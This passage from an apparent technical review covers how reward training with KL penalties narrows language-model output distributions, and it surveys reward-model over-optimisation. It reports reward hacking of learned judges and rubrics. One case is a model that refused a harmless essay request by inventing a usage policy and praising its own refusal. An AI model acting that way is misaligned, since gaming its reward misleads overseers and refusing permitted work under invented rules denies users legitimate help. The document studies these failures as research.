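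Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for wanting only one good output per input from a summariser or translator, but they give two reasons to care about the rest of the distribution. First, a full distribution measures the model's uncertainty, which is often well calibrated in large models and matters when mistakes have serious consequences. Second, the most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can find better ones. In translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding samples many candidates and picks the one most similar on average to the others. In question answering, self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer.

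The first reason is the stronger one. In the 60/40 question, the reward-optimal distribution no longer contains the information that X is wrong in 40% of cases, so no decoding method can recover it from the model's probabilities. The second reason applies mainly to likelihood-trained models, because minimum Bayes risk decoding searches for the output with the highest average score, which a perfectly reward-trained model would already produce.

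The objection is also stronger for some tasks than for others. In the comments on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, someone asks about models that query a search engine or talk with a person. The reply is that training would probably still collapse the model's choice to a single best action in each situation, and that this is arguably desirable there.

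### Adding a KL penalty

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Write p₀(y) for the probability of text y under the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty. The objective becomes

J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − β KL(p‖p₀)

For a distribution free to take any shape, the optimum follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Differentiate with respect to p(y), and add a constant λ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

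R(y) − β [log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for log p(y) gives log p₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every text. Taking exponentials gives the optimum, which will be written p*:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting p* back into the objective gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*)

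The first term does not depend on p, so J increases only when the model moves closer to p*, and it is highest when the model equals p*.

A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, and as β shrinks to zero the optimum approaches the collapsed distribution. In the 60/40 question, the average rewards of X and Y are 0.6 and 0.4. If the reference model starts at the data frequencies, the penalised optimum gives X a probability of 0.65 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the probability of Y is about one in a billion. The penalty reduces the loss of calibration but does not prevent it, because X earns more than Y on average and so always gains probability.

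### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for p* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the evidence, and p* is the posterior.

In the simplest case, β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a judge finds the text inoffensive, so exp(R(y)) is that probability. Suppose the reference model gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge would pass them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each reply gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.18, which sum to 0.5. Dividing by that sum gives the posterior, 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36, which is the distribution of replies given that the judge passes them. The reply most likely to be judged offensive drops from 50% to 10%, while the other two keep their ratio of three to two.

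Under this reading, dividing the reward by β raises the judge's probability to the power 1/β. One judgement at β = 0.1 therefore has the same effect as ten independent judges all passing the text, and at β = 0.001 it has the effect of a thousand. The posterior then becomes far more certain than the evidence justifies, unless the reward carries that much information.

A neural network may not be able to represent the posterior exactly. Reward training with the penalty searches for the closest distribution the network can represent, measured by the reverse divergence KL(p‖p*). This is called variational inference. Another method is to filter the model's output without changing the model. For example, a program can keep a chatbot from swearing by discarding every reply that contains a swear word and sampling again. All other replies keep their relative probabilities. Korbak and colleagues conclude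 that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate problems, and that each can go wrong independently.

They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. Maximising reward without a divergence leads to degenerate text. They cite generative distributional control, which minimises the forward divergence to a target, as evidence that a method without reinforcement learning can work about as well as penalised reward training. They infer that the penalised method succeeds because of the divergence. However, the objective is the same under either description, so changing the framework does not change what a given training run will do. By their own account, the Bayesian view is also little help in choosing settings such as β, which determines how much of the original variety survives.

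### Approaching the target from the other direction

The same kind of target appeared earlier in work that avoided reinforcement learning. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, began with an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the expected reward, weighted by a temperature τ. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every text the same probability. For an input with reference answer y*, the optimum is therefore

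q(y | y*) = exp(R(y, y*)/τ) / Z

where R(y, y*) scores y against the reference. Reinforcement learning would minimise KL(p‖q), which requires samples from the model. Reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) minimises KL(q‖p), which requires samples from q. For suitable rewards, those are easy to get:

1. Take a reference text from the training data.
2. Draw a number of edits at random, with probabilities that depend on τ and on how many texts lie at that distance.
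3. Apply that many random edits, such as replacing one word with another.
4. Train the model on the edited text with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

At τ = 0 the text stays unedited and the method is ordinary likelihood training. The samples come from q, which does not change as the model learns, so training can start from a random network, unlike with REINFORCE.

Norouzi and colleagues tested the method on speech recognition, using the negative edit distance from the reference as the reward. The error rate on phones, the basic sounds of speech, fell from 22.18% with likelihood training to 19.89% at τ = 0.9, averaged over four runs. At that temperature, almost all the training targets were edited versions of the reference. In English-to-French translation, average BLEU rose from 36.50 to 36.91. The translation reward counted only word substitutions, so the model was not trained on BLEU.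 Both tests scored a single decoded output per input, so neither shows how the method changed the rest of the distribution.

With one reference per input and a model that can represent any distribution, both directions lead to q. The 60/40 question has two references, so the two methods give different results. Ma and colleagues show that RAML converges to the average of the two targets, one built around X and one around Y. Entropy-regularised reward training instead uses the average reward inside the exponential. With a reward of 1 for a match and τ = 0.1, RAML gives X a probability of 0.60, while the reward objective gives it 0.88. As τ approaches zero, the probability of X approaches 0.6 under RAML and 1 under the reward objective.

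Ma and colleagues treat RAML's average as an approximation to the second target, because the second target's most probable output always follows the Bayes decision rule. RAML is better than the second target for calibration, because at a low temperature it keeps the 60/40 split that the reward objective loses. In their experiments on named entities, sentence structure and translation, RAML scored higher than likelihood training on each task's own metric, but likelihood training produced more exact matches.

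### How concentrated the penalised optimum is

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, start from the same formula for p* and reach a less reassuring conclusion than Korbak and colleagues. They compare two texts, A and B. The normalising constant Z cancels, which leaves

p*(A) / p*(B) = [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] × exp[(R(A) − R(B)) / β]

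Suppose A and B are both good answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. At β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's in the optimal distribution is (0.5/0.3) × exp(1), or about 4.5. At β = 0.01 it is (0.5/0.3) × exp(10), or about 37,000, and a user would practically never see B. The ratio grows exponentially with the difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting, at which a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two texts more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, even if the reference model rated them equally likely.

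Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus does not avoid this, because the reward difference still ends up in the exponent.

The probability ratio between two texts doesn't by itself show how varied the whole distribution is, because that also depends on the number of texts. If one text has a reward of 1.0 and 100,000 others have 0.9, all with the same reference probability, then at β = 0.01 the best text gets only 18% of the total probability. Long outputs have vast numbers of nearly equivalent wordings, so the target distribution can be spread over many texts even when the ratios look extreme. But at β = 0.001, it would take about 10⁴⁴ texts with a reward of 0.9 to hold the best text to 18%.

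If A and B instead earn equal rewards, the exponential cancels and their ratio stays at p₀(A)/p₀(B) for every β, so weakening the penalty does not change it. This applies to correct answers in tasks with automatic checks, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. In the example, the ratio stays at 1.67. If the reference model put its remaining 0.2 probability on wrong answers and β is small, A ends at 0.625 and B at 0.375. If the reference model had given A 0.79 and B 0.01, A would still be 79 times as likely as B after perfect training.

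GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward samples have a high probability. This standard is demanding, because the optimum is exactly as varied among the correct answers as the reference model was, and training has removed only the wrong ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because no output ever reaches a probability of zero. That standard is too weak to be useful, since a text with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will in practice never appear.

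When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, a single value of β makes two texts equally likely:

β = (R(B) − R(A)) / (log p₀(A) − log p₀(B))

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two peaks are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the first peak was more likely after training at β = 0.15, and the second was more likely at β = 0.10. With many good texts, each pair balances at its own β, so no single β generally balances them all. If one text has both the higher reward and the higher reference probability, as A does in the earlier example, no positive β balances the pair.

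### Why a forward penalty is not enough

Since the forward divergence heavily penalises a model for dropping texts that the reference distribution contains, an obvious idea is to use KL(p₀‖p) as the penalty instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has another form:

p(y) = β p₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Texts with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. For unequal rewards the loss of variety is milder, but it still happens. The table adds to A and B a third, wrong answer with a reference probability of 0.2 and a reward of zero, and calculates how many times as likely A is as B.

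| β | Ratio with reverse penalty | Ratio with forward penalty | A's probability with forward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 37,000 | 34 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 4.5 × 10⁴³ | 330 | 0.997 |

With the forward penalty and β = 0.01, B keeps a probability of about 3%, so a user might occasionally see it, though most of the probability still goes to A. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a bound for whole strategies instead of single texts. If the best strategy earns at least Δ more reward than any other, the others together have at most β/Δ times their probability under the reference model. In the example with β = 0.01, the bound is (0.01/0.1) × 0.5 = 5%.

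People expect a forward divergence to preserve variety because of how it behaves in a different problem, fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose the target has two peaks and the model can only form a single bell curve. Minimising the reverse divergence places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward divergence stretches it across both. A model flexible enough to form two peaks can match the target under either divergence. Its variety then depends on the shape of the target, which a penalty in either direction only partly determines.

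Penalising a forward divergence from the reference model is different from minimising a forward divergence to a target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that reward training with a forward penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward divergence to any fixed target. Minimising KL(p*‖p) would mean likelihood training on samples from p*, much as RAML trains on samples from q. Those samples are hard to get when the reward is a learned judge or a test, because nobody can draw directly from p*. Methods that generate many texts, keep the high-scoring ones and train on them can be seen as approximations, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds its own approximation from groups of samples. Even a model that matched p* perfectly would be as concentrated as p* is. Other researchers have tried different divergences in practice, including Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *The Choice of Divergence*.

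### Rewards that make good answers equally likely

If the target is the problem, one can change the reward so that the target has the desired shape. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Training proceeds as usual except for a change to the rewards in each batch of samples:

1. Choose a threshold above which a text counts as good.
2. Among the good texts in the batch, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
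3. Leave the rewards of texts below the threshold unchanged.
4. Replace the reward of every good text y with R(z) + β [log p₀(z) − log p₀(y)].

Putting the new reward into the formula for p* cancels p₀(y), so every good text gets the same weight, p₀(z) exp(R(z)/β). In the running example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0. B's reward becomes 1.0 + 0.1 × log(0.5/0.3), or about 1.05. The extra 0.05 offsets B's lower reference probability, so A and B become equally likely.

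In the first test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated this with several penalty strengths and random seeds. With the ordinary reverse penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers at nearly equal rates.

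A second test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with a learned reward. The test reward in the table below comes from a different reward model. The last column estimates the number of distinct answers among ten samples for the same prompt, with standard errors of about 0.25.

| Training | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
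| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

MARA was added to RLOO, a standard algorithm that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline. The forward version of MARA produced 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO alone, about twice the standard error of the difference. The reverse version's gain was within the error. A separate measure based on differences in meaning did not improve. It was 0.192 for RLOO, 0.186 for the reverse version and 0.193 for the forward version. Ordinary reward training had reduced the number of distinct answers only slightly, so there was little collapse for MARA to repair in this test.

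The last test used models that write molecules as strings of characters. Given 10,000 evaluations of the reward, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules scoring above 0.80 on one task, while the standard algorithm found 6,569. On a second task, MARA found 5,635 and the standard algorithm 5,433. Broader measures of chemical variety were about the same. With a different value of a tuning parameter, the standard algorithm did better on the second task, finding 5,544 molecules to MARA's 5,353.

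MARA depends heavily on an accurate reward. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it in effect reduces the KL penalty for high-reward samples. Normally, that penalty keeps a strange text that scores well by mistake unlikely, because the reference model gives it a tiny probability. Under MARA's target, such a text becomes as likely as any good one. The method also equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of meanings, so an answer with a thousand acceptable wordings would get a thousand times the probability of an answer with one.

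Another way to reshape the optimum is to make probability proportional to reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) divides each reward by the fraction of the group's samples that reached the same outcome, so common outcomes earn less per sample. If A and B are the only possible outcomes, A ends up with probability 0.53 and B with 0.47, however unequal their starting probabilities were. When every wrong answer earns zero, this works much like MARA. With graded rewards, many mediocre outcomes could together get most of the probability. For example, a thousand outcomes with reward 0.1 would get a hundred times as much probability in total as one outcome with reward 1.

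### Agreement, disagreement and shared assumptions

Korbak's and GX-Chen's groups agree on the formula for the penalised optimum, and both treat reward training as matching a target distribution. Korbak's group uses the penalty to explain why penalised training keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model, whereas GX-Chen's group argues that at common settings the target has little diversity left. Both can be right, because the amount of diversity that survives depends on how large β is relative to the differences in reward between good texts. The penalty preserves much of the original variety when β is similar in size to those differences, but very little when β is a hundredth of their size.

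The two groups also have different ideas of a good result. Korbak's Bayesian target keeps the reference model's preferences except where the reward provides evidence against them, so two correct answers that start at 79 to 1 should stay at that ratio. GX-Chen's target makes all good answers equally likely. Neither target guarantees calibration. In the 60/40 question, MARA with a threshold low enough to include both answers would give each a probability of 0.5, which is more varied than the data and underconfident about X. Increasing variety can therefore make a model's probabilities less accurate.

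Both analyses describe the distribution that training would reach if it solved the problem exactly. They assume the probability of each text can be adjusted freely, but a real network uses the same weights for every input, so raising the probability of one text changes the probabilities of many others. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the target may lie outside what a network can represent. If it does, the direction of the divergence matters again, because the reverse divergence that penalised training minimises favours covering part of the target well over covering all of it.

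Real training also uses a limited number of samples and usually stops before it reaches the optimum. Stopping early can leave a model more varied than its target, but training can also overshoot and leave it less varied. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so the ideal distribution keeps the starting model's ratio between them. A few runs still collapsed onto 2, the number the starting model favoured less, which the formula for p* cannot explain. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also notes that the penalised optimum gives no incentive to change the ratios among correct answers, although researchers often see variety fall in practice.

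## Human ratings as a check on learned rewards

The theory assumes the reward is given, but for most uses of a language model nobody has a formula for quality. ROUGE is a poor substitute, since raters in the experiment by Paulus and colleagues found the summaries with the best ROUGE scores the hardest to read. Researchers next built the reward from human ratings.

### Turning choices into a reward

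People struggle to give texts consistent marks, so researchers usually ask them to choose between outputs for the same input. The reward model that learns to predict these choices is typically a language model with a new last layer, which outputs one number, r, instead of next-token probabilities. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

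If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. The loss is the negative log-probability of the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B (with natural logarithms). This is the same likelihood training as before, applied to choices instead of words. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary.

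The reward model's score then replaces ROUGE as the reward, and no reference summary is needed. But the reward model learned from a limited set of texts. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward model has to extrapolate as training changes what the language model writes.

### What the first raters preferred

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their raters picked the best of four texts, which needs only a small extension of the formula. 5,000 choices were enough to train the model for style. Raters preferred its story continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time when the aim was a positive tone, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

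The summarization task used 60,000 human choices. During training, the researchers kept collecting new choices on the current model's output and retraining the reward model. The table shows the share of texts for which at least two of three raters preferred the reward-trained model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Likelihood-trained model | 97% | 80% |
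| Human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| First sentences of the source (up to three) | 45% | 40% |

ROUGE ranked the models differently. On news articles, the likelihood-trained model averaged 31.1 across three ROUGE scores and the reward-trained model 28.7.

The model beat human writers 96% of the time, more often than a model of its size should. It had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copying kept the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found 29 of 30 news summaries free of unsupported statements, compared with 19 of 30 from the likelihood-trained model. Accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, but they probably relied on checking for copying because it is quick and let them work faster.

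So the ratings were also flawed, and the final evaluation could not reveal the flaw because the same pool of raters had supplied the training data. The comparison with the first sentences of the source and the researchers' own reading revealed it. On the four-way choices for Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the raters only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

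In a 2020 follow-up study, OpenAI used Reddit posts again and supervised the raters more closely. Raters preferred summaries from a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times as large. They also judged summaries optimised for the reward model better than those optimised for ROUGE.

The same study tested how far the reward model could be trusted. The researchers optimised models against it to different degrees, moving them further and further from the starting model, and asked people to rate the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising, but people's actual preference rose at first, then levelled off and fell. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in how the reward measures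 quality.

### The curve of true against proxy reward

Measuring that curve properly takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's preferences between pairs of texts. They then trained a language model against a proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

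Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

R = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a were 1 and b were 0.5, the peak would come at d ≈ 2.7, a divergence of about 7.4 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), with a gain of 1.36. At d ≈ 7.4 the gain would be back to zero, and the model would write no better than when it started. The proxy's score would still be going up.

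Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so true reward peaked higher and at a greater distance. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than guessing. The size of the language model under training mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but true reward peaked at nearly the same distance for both.

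Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the true reward by half as much as the proxy score, however strong the selection. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as texts become less like the reward model's training data.

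Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. The penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference model, and runs with a penalty did reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance, but their true reward was no higher. The penalty acted like early stopping, since a run without it would have had the same true reward if stopped at the same distance. The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds in general, the penalty protects against a faulty reward only by limiting how far the model moves.

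Methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's choices are used as a proxy for true quality.

### Does the pattern hold for current judges?

Many recent training runs use a language-model judge, a model that reads an output and grades it in words or numbers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the scores of a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained language models against them. When the trained judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the language models eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell.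 Using bigger trained judges delayed the fall and raised the peak before it, but neither bigger judges nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Grading against a written list of criteria, or rubric, has the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge and used a stronger judge to grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

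More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, increasing comparisons from a thousand to a million multiplies the attainable gain by only about 1.4. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They selected or reweighted sampled texts and did not train a language model by reinforcement learning.

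A more accurate judge is not always a better source of reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of short stories that reason before choosing with judges that answer at once. On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, which was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak gold rating. One model trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. A smaller check with another judge was inconclusive.

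Liu and colleagues read their models' outputs and found a fault that automatic scores had not revealed. They had trained the models with reasoning judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, and the models' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But when asked for an essay on habits for success, one model refused, cited a usage policy it had made up to forbid the request, and added a note praising its refusal. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The same model scored 89.6% for creative writing on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, ahead of several much stronger models.

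Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors in applying a rubric from errors in the rubric itself, which can lead even an accurate judge to reward worse answers if it omits something important. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even after training with the strong judge, judges who saw no rubric preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

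A counterexample comes from mathematics, where correctness is easier to judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge built by their own company, with scores adjusted to match the actual chance that an answer is correct. Training against it raised a small model's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, level with training on the answer key, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the judge. However, the run lasted only 100 steps, well short of the point where the medical scores began to fall. When they trained on problems the model mostly failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% of them were correct.

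It also helps to collect new human choices as the model changes, which Ziegler's group did. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the resulting model's summaries, by 64% to 36%, to those from a model whose reward model was trained only on human choices between the starting model's outputs. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

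Few of these recent measurements include many human ratings. Their "true" scores come from stronger models, some of which were checked against people. Mahmoud's panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. That is reassuring for ordinary answers, but Liu's made-up policies show that training can produce outputs on which a normally reliable judge fails.

### A wrong reward and a narrow distribution

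Two of the reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for their KL penalty are that it acts as an entropy bonus and that it keeps the model's outputs in the range where the reward model is valid. The first addresses the narrowing that even a correct reward can cause, and the second addresses a reward that mismeasures quality.

Training on human preferences can narrow a model's output distribution even when the reward model has learned those preferences exactly. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and the penalty strength is 0.1, the penalised optimum makes A about 58 times as likely as B. B's probability falls to under 2%, although 40% of people prefer it.

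Human ratings of this model would improve. Half the time, the reference model would also answer A, and raters would split evenly. The other half, it would answer B, and raters would prefer A 60% of the time. The trained model's overall win rate would be about 55%. A rater who sees one answer from each model cannot tell that the trained model would give almost everyone the same one.

Ratings can therefore detect a reward that mismeasures quality, provided the raters take the time to read and do not share the reward's errors. Raters caught the broken sentences that ROUGE rewarded and the decline in the 2020 study, but in 2019 the raters' shortcut was part of the problem. Rating outputs one at a time, or against another model's, cannot detect when a model's outputs narrow around good answers.

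In practice the two faults often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a loss of variety. In the rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model trained on the full rubric also came to give template-like, low-entropy answers. They then removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no fixed trick would always produce a high reward. Those runs kept more variety late in training, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 7 points higher on science questions under the stronger judge. At least some of the narrowing therefore probably came from flaws in the reward.

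When a model's answers are good, finding narrowing requires comparing several outputs for the same input. Ziegler's raters could do this in the style tests, where they saw four continuations of each input, two from each model. But they were asked to pick the best of the four, so two identical continuations would have counted the same as two different ones.

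## Simulations and training runs that track token probabilities

A researcher with access to the network can read the probability of every token before and after training, whereas a rater sees only one or a few outputs. Researchers first compared these probabilities in translation models and more recently in large language models. They agree that reward training usually sharpens the next-token distribution, but disagree about why.

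### Sharpening under a constant reward

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, asked how much of the gain from reward training comes from the reward. They gave every output a reward of 1, which carries no information about quality, so any change in the model must come from the training procedure.

On average, the logits should not change. Suppose the tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each has its own logit, the number that softmax turns into a probability. REINFORCE raises the sampled token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. With a step size of 0.5, sampling A raises A's logit by 0.2, and sampling B or C lowers it by 0.3. A is sampled 60% of the time, so its logit changes by an average of 0.6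 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0. The average changes for B and C are also zero.

But training takes one step at a time, and the possible steps differ:

| Sampled token | Chance | New probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.18 |
| B | 30% | 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 1.37 |
| C | 10% | 0.52, 0.30, 0.18 | 1.46 |

Six in ten steps strengthen the token that was already most probable. The steps that weaken it are rarer but larger, and a short training run may include few of them. Averaged over all three cases, entropy still falls slightly, from 1.30 to 1.27 bits. Choshen and colleagues call this concentration of probability the peakiness effect.

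One simulation used a single softmax layer over 30,715 tokens, the vocabulary of a real translation system. The starting logits came from a trained model translating real sentences. One training step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85 across 10,000 starting distributions.

They then made the reward informative. The target token received a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens received 1, and all others received 0. Within 100,000 steps, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so one token had practically all the probability. The target became the most probable token in that time only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million steps.

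Much of this follows from the average REINFORCE update, which changes a token's logit by the token's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1, the target has a probability of 0.05 and a reward of 2, and the remaining 0.35 is spread over tokens with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the leader's logit rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the target's at only 0.05 × 1.3 = 0.065, even though the target has twice the reward. The target's logit starts to rise faster than the leader's once the zero-reward tokens have lost most of their probability, but by then the target may be too rare for the model to sample.

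The effect was milder in a real German-to-English translation model trained with BLEU as the reward. Average next-token entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. Most of the visible changes in rank were reference tokens moving from second place to first. When Choshen and colleagues repeated the run with a constant reward, BLEU rose to 30.72, nearly the same gain. They concluded that at least some of the gains others had credited to the reward may have come from sharpening.

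### The reply from Kiegeland and Kreutzer

If a constant reward works as well as a real one, reward training cannot teach a model new preferences. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested this under more conditions in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. In one set of runs, they reward-trained a German-to-English model on the same talks it had already learned from by likelihood training. In the other, the model had learned from a collection built for news translation, so the talks were new to it.

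Choshen and colleagues also tested minimum risk training, a common alternative to REINFORCE in translation. It samples several translations of a sentence (five in their runs), rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and raises the average reward under those rescaled probabilities. A sample's probability therefore rises only if its reward is above the group's average, which has much the same effect as a baseline. They proved that this method does not, strictly, maximise expected reward. In a small example with a single weight, the best value is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295.

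The table gives BLEU with a beam of five and the change in the average probability of the top token.

| Training | BLEU, familiar talks | Top token | BLEU, new talks | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | +1% | 20.35 | +115% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU | 34.24 | +25% | 22.62 | +89% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU minus baseline | 34.40 | +28% | 24.53 | +95% |
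| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | +33% | 27.08 | +104% |
| Likelihood, on reference translations | – | – | 29.38 | +25% |

On the new talks, the constant reward sharpened the model more than any other method but did not improve BLEU, so sharpening alone is not enough to raise the score. An informative reward added 2 to 7 points, and the size of the gain depended mostly on whether training could lower the probability of below-average translations as well as raise the probability of good ones. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 during training gave 23.82 BLEU, and sampling at 1.2 gave 21.58, so the model learned more on unfamiliar text when it explored less. On the familiar talks, a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, which shows that training can raise low-ranked tokens.

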